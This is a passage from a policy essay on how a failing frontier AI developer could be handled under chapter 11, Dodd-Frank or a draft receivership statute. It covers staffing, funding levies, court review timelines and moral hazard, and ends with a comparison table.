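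CAISI looks like a better source of technical staff. If Congress made testing mandatory, its engineers would already know each large developer's models. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI hire quickly and pay competitively, under rules like those for the federal program that subsidizes chip factories, and bringing in researchers on temporary assignments. But a researcher on leave from a rival should not see a failed company's code. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Having so few labs would also help a receiver, because one team could become familiar with all of them.

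In its first week, the team would have to:

- take over the accounts and keys that control access to the weights
- keep the security staff and the people who watch for misuse, although they bring in no revenue
- decide which training runs to stop
- call the customers who cannot switch quickly.

An ordinary receiver looking for savings could easily get the second task wrong by cutting the team that handles misuse while customers can still use the model. The model may then be more dangerous than it was before the company failed.

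### Close it, keep it or hand it over

Title II requires the FDIC to liquidate a failed company and forbids the agency to act for the purpose of preserving it. New Consensus would instead turn a failed AI developer into a nonprofit research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The institute would work on AI safety and give academic and nonprofit researchers access to the models, and it could not make mass layoffs. New Consensus worries that a sale to a large surviving company would concentrate the industry further, and argues that the public paid for much of the early research and should keep the result.

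The worry about concentration is reasonable, since the most likely buyers are Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But the institute would be extremely expensive. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in half a year, while CERN's annual budget is well under $2 billion. With a budget like CERN's, the institute could study old models but not train new ones to compete with the leading companies. Wide access to the weights would also make it harder to keep them from foreign adversaries, one of the dangers New Consensus wants to prevent.

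Under the plan, the government would pay for equipment at its current value and for intellectual property that has already earned revenue, but nothing for goodwill or expected profits. This would stop officials from paying bubble prices. However, it might also pay nothing for a finished model that had not yet gone on sale, and creditors would surely argue that the Constitution entitles them to the model's fair value. The government would also take on the failed company's senior debt, so those lenders would apparently get their money back. That provision is odd in a plan to end bailouts, and a drafter should leave it out.

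A statute could follow the more modest model of Britain's energy market. More than two dozen suppliers failed there in 2021 and 2022, and the regulator moved most of their customers to rivals within days. Bulb, with about 1.7 million customers, was too large for that. A court appointed administrators with a duty to keep supplying energy, the government lent them money, and a rival took over the customers about a year later.

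The draft follows the Bulb model. The receiver must keep the service running for up to 12 months while customers move or a buyer takes over. It would not train new leading models unless a buyer paid for the work. New Consensus would also automatically send any bankruptcy sale of a failed developer's assets to the committee that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses. The draft includes this precaution because it would add little burden.

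### Who pays when there are only five companies

Under Dodd-Frank, large financial companies cover any loss to the Treasury from a receivership. A statute for AI developers could charge the AI industry instead, but the industry has too few companies to spread a large loss widely. If a receivership lost $4 billion and four rivals split the bill equally, each would owe $1 billion, possibly during the same slump that caused the failure. A charge that large could push the weakest rival closer to failure.

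A proposal in Lawfare takes a similar approach to catastrophic harm. If an AI system caused more damage than its developer could pay for, the other frontier developers would be jointly liable for the rest. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against a failed competitor. This could give developers a reason to care about each other's safety. Joint liability would work less well for insolvency, because a company usually gains customers when a rival goes broke and so has no wish to prevent it. States usually limit what an insurer pays each year, often to about 2 percent of its premiums, and a levy on AI companies would need a similar cap.

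New Consensus would collect the money in advance, through a tax on high-end chips and large training runs and through premiums from designated companies. The premiums would be higher for companies with more debt, more dangerous models or worse safety records. Of these factors, only debt has much effect on the cost of an insolvency. A drafter who wants to charge companies for danger should do it in a liability law, where the amount a company pays can reflect the harm.

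Collecting from suppliers would widen the base. Cloud companies and chipmakers receive most of what developers spend and are much richer than the developers. A 1 percent charge on computing purchases would raise about $0.7 billion from Anthropic's contracts alone in the year after September 2026. Suppliers would probably pass some of the charge on to developers, but would still have a small reason to ask whether their customers could pay.

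Under the draft, the developer's own reserve funds the receivership first. If the reserve runs out, the Treasury lends to the receiver and is repaid before existing creditors. The covered companies and their largest suppliers, but not banks, pay any shortfall over several years, subject to an annual cap.

### How fast a court must rule

Title II's 24-hour limit is meant to prevent a run, which is much less of a danger at an AI developer than at a bank.

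The proposals for emergency control over models divide the time in other ways. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pairs emergency powers with "prompt judicial review". One of the alternative safeguards Anthropic proposes would make the agency go to court for every remedy. In urgent cases, the agency could impose temporary measures, which would end after a set period unless a judge upheld them.

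The FRONTIER Act would give courts a weaker role. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. If the Secretary never issued a final order, a developer could lose its best model for 45 days without a judge reviewing whether the facts supported the provisional order. The bill would bar the Secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

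In an insolvency case, the statute can give the judge more time, because the reserve pays for the service during the review. The draft allows 14 days. During that time, suppliers may not cut off the developer, the judge can review every finding, and the main creditors and customers can be heard. If the judge misses the deadline, the developer stays open under its own managers, whereas under Title II the government would take over the company.

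### The case for leaving it to bankruptcy

A skeptic can object that chapter 11 would already do most of this. It keeps the company open and most suppliers in place, and a developer that serves its customers at a large profit should be able to find a lender. Leicht adds that much of the money in the AI boom is still only promised, for unbuilt data centers and unshipped chips. A court can cancel those promises without destroying any existing assets.

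Congress has also adapted bankruptcy law for special businesses. In a railroad bankruptcy, the court must consider the public interest as well as the creditors' interests. When a bankrupt company plans to sell personal data in violation of its privacy policy, an independent ombudsman can advise the judge, as one did when the genetic testing company 23andMe failed in 2025. This procedure already addresses part of New Consensus's fear that a failed developer's user data could end up with data brokers.

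The main reply is that lenders can disappear in a slump, as they did for General Motors in 2009, but this justifies only an emergency loan, which Congress could provide within chapter 11. Four amendments would achieve most of what the draft does: the reserve, the right to keep part of a computing contract, a security review before any sale of model weights, and a government loan that ranks ahead of existing creditors.

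The case for the full statute therefore depends on what managers might do in chapter 11, where they stay in charge. They might bet the remaining cash on one more training run while a hospital doesn't know whether its service will last the month. A judge can appoint a trustee to replace them, but this takes time and usually requires evidence of misconduct or serious mismanagement. Whether that risk justifies a new kind of receivership is a close call, though it clearly doesn't for a developer whose customers can switch to another provider.

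### Would it signal a rescue?

Britain propped up the East India Company in the 1770s because its failure would have damaged the empire's trade and administration. Leicht opens with this example and argues that a developer gains from looking too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes, because politicians become reluctant to withdraw their support and investors worry less about risky deals. An official list of companies too important to close suddenly would give the developers on it that reputation without any effort on their part.

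General Electric and MetLife both worked to end their designations, which is some evidence against the idea that companies see designation as a valuable favor. An AI developer might see it as one, because it needs far more outside money than an insurer does, and some AI companies have already shown interest in joining Europe's list of critical suppliers.

The draft reduces the problem in two ways. First, a company goes on the list because of its size, so investors can't infer from the listing whether the government would step in. Second, the government lends to the service, while the old lenders and shareholders take their losses. A bond investor who reads the statute carefully should therefore demand a higher interest rate.

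Customers could become careless too, because a bank that expects a year of guaranteed service has less reason to test a second model. The receiver could charge more each month so that customers who can leave do so early.

A statute might also protect the largest companies from competition. Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Two of the leading developers are proposing these rules, and they can afford to comply. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, answers that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the top, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. His answer is convincing for the bill's heaviest duties, because a start-up with $5 billion in revenue can afford a continuity plan. It is less convincing for Anthropic's framework,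 which starts at $500 million in revenue, measured over one year instead of three.

### Would rules for whole industries work better?

If the worry is that hospitals and banks depend on one supplier, their regulators could require each of them to keep a tested alternative. No AI developer would get special status, and the rule would also help them cope with outages, price increases and government orders. Similar rules already exist for banks and their suppliers, and Congress could extend the idea to hospitals and utilities.

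Requiring organizations that rely on an AI developer to have a tested backup is the easiest place to start. It would reduce the problem a receivership has to solve, but not eliminate it. If thousands of organizations named the same rival as their backup and all switched in one week, the rival might not have enough computing power to serve them. Several regulators would also have to agree on what counts as a tested backup.

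Supporters of a statute can also point out that the government would intervene even without one. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration already controls the release of powerful models through something like a licensing system, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Officials who lacked suitable powers improvised in the 2008 financial crisis, and officials would probably improvise again if an AI developer failed.

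Even a good law could fail if it is badly timed. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state AI laws before a federal agency can do its job, neither the state laws nor the agency will be protecting anyone. In an insolvency statute, the reserve and the contract clause can take effect quickly because companies can comply without waiting for a new agency. The receivership should start only when the FDIC and CAISI have the staff and have rehearsed a takeover.

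### Two failures under three laws

Suppose two developers run out of cash in a slump. One sells mostly to programmers and offices, and its rivals have enough spare computing capacity to take on its customers. The other runs systems inside hospitals and power companies, which would need nine months to switch providers. Unless the table says otherwise, neither developer was designated under Dodd-Frank beforehand.

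| | Chapter 11 | Dodd-Frank as it stands | The draft statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals ready:** who takes charge | Existing managers, under a judge | Nobody new. Title II is closed to a company that fails the revenue test | Existing managers, in chapter 11. The receivership does not open |
| **Rivals ready:** customers | Most switch within weeks. A few may lose service if the cash runs out | Same as chapter 11 | Most switch within weeks. The reserve covers 90 days for the rest |
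| **Rivals ready:** lenders | Share what the business sells for | Same as chapter 11 | Same as chapter 11 |
| **Rivals ready:** model weights | Usually go to the highest bidder | Same as chapter 11 | Go to the highest bidder that passes a security review |
| **No substitute:** who takes charge | Existing managers, under a judge | The FDIC, if the Council designated the developer earlier and its failure would seriously harm financial stability. Otherwise as in chapter 11 | The FDIC with CAISI's engineers, after a hearing within 14 days |
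| **No substitute:** customers | Keep their service only if somebody lends, which is doubtful in a slump | Keep their service in a bridge company if Title II applies | Keep their service for up to 12 months, at rising prices |
| **No substitute:** who finances the service | A private lender | The Treasury, with large financial companies covering any loss | The reserve, then the Treasury, with AI companies and their suppliers covering any loss |
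| **No substitute:** lenders | Share what is left, after the new lender | Share what is left, after the Treasury | Share what is left, after the Treasury |
| **No substitute:** main danger | Service stops before customers can move | Officials find that they have no power to act | Customers and investors come to expect a rescue |
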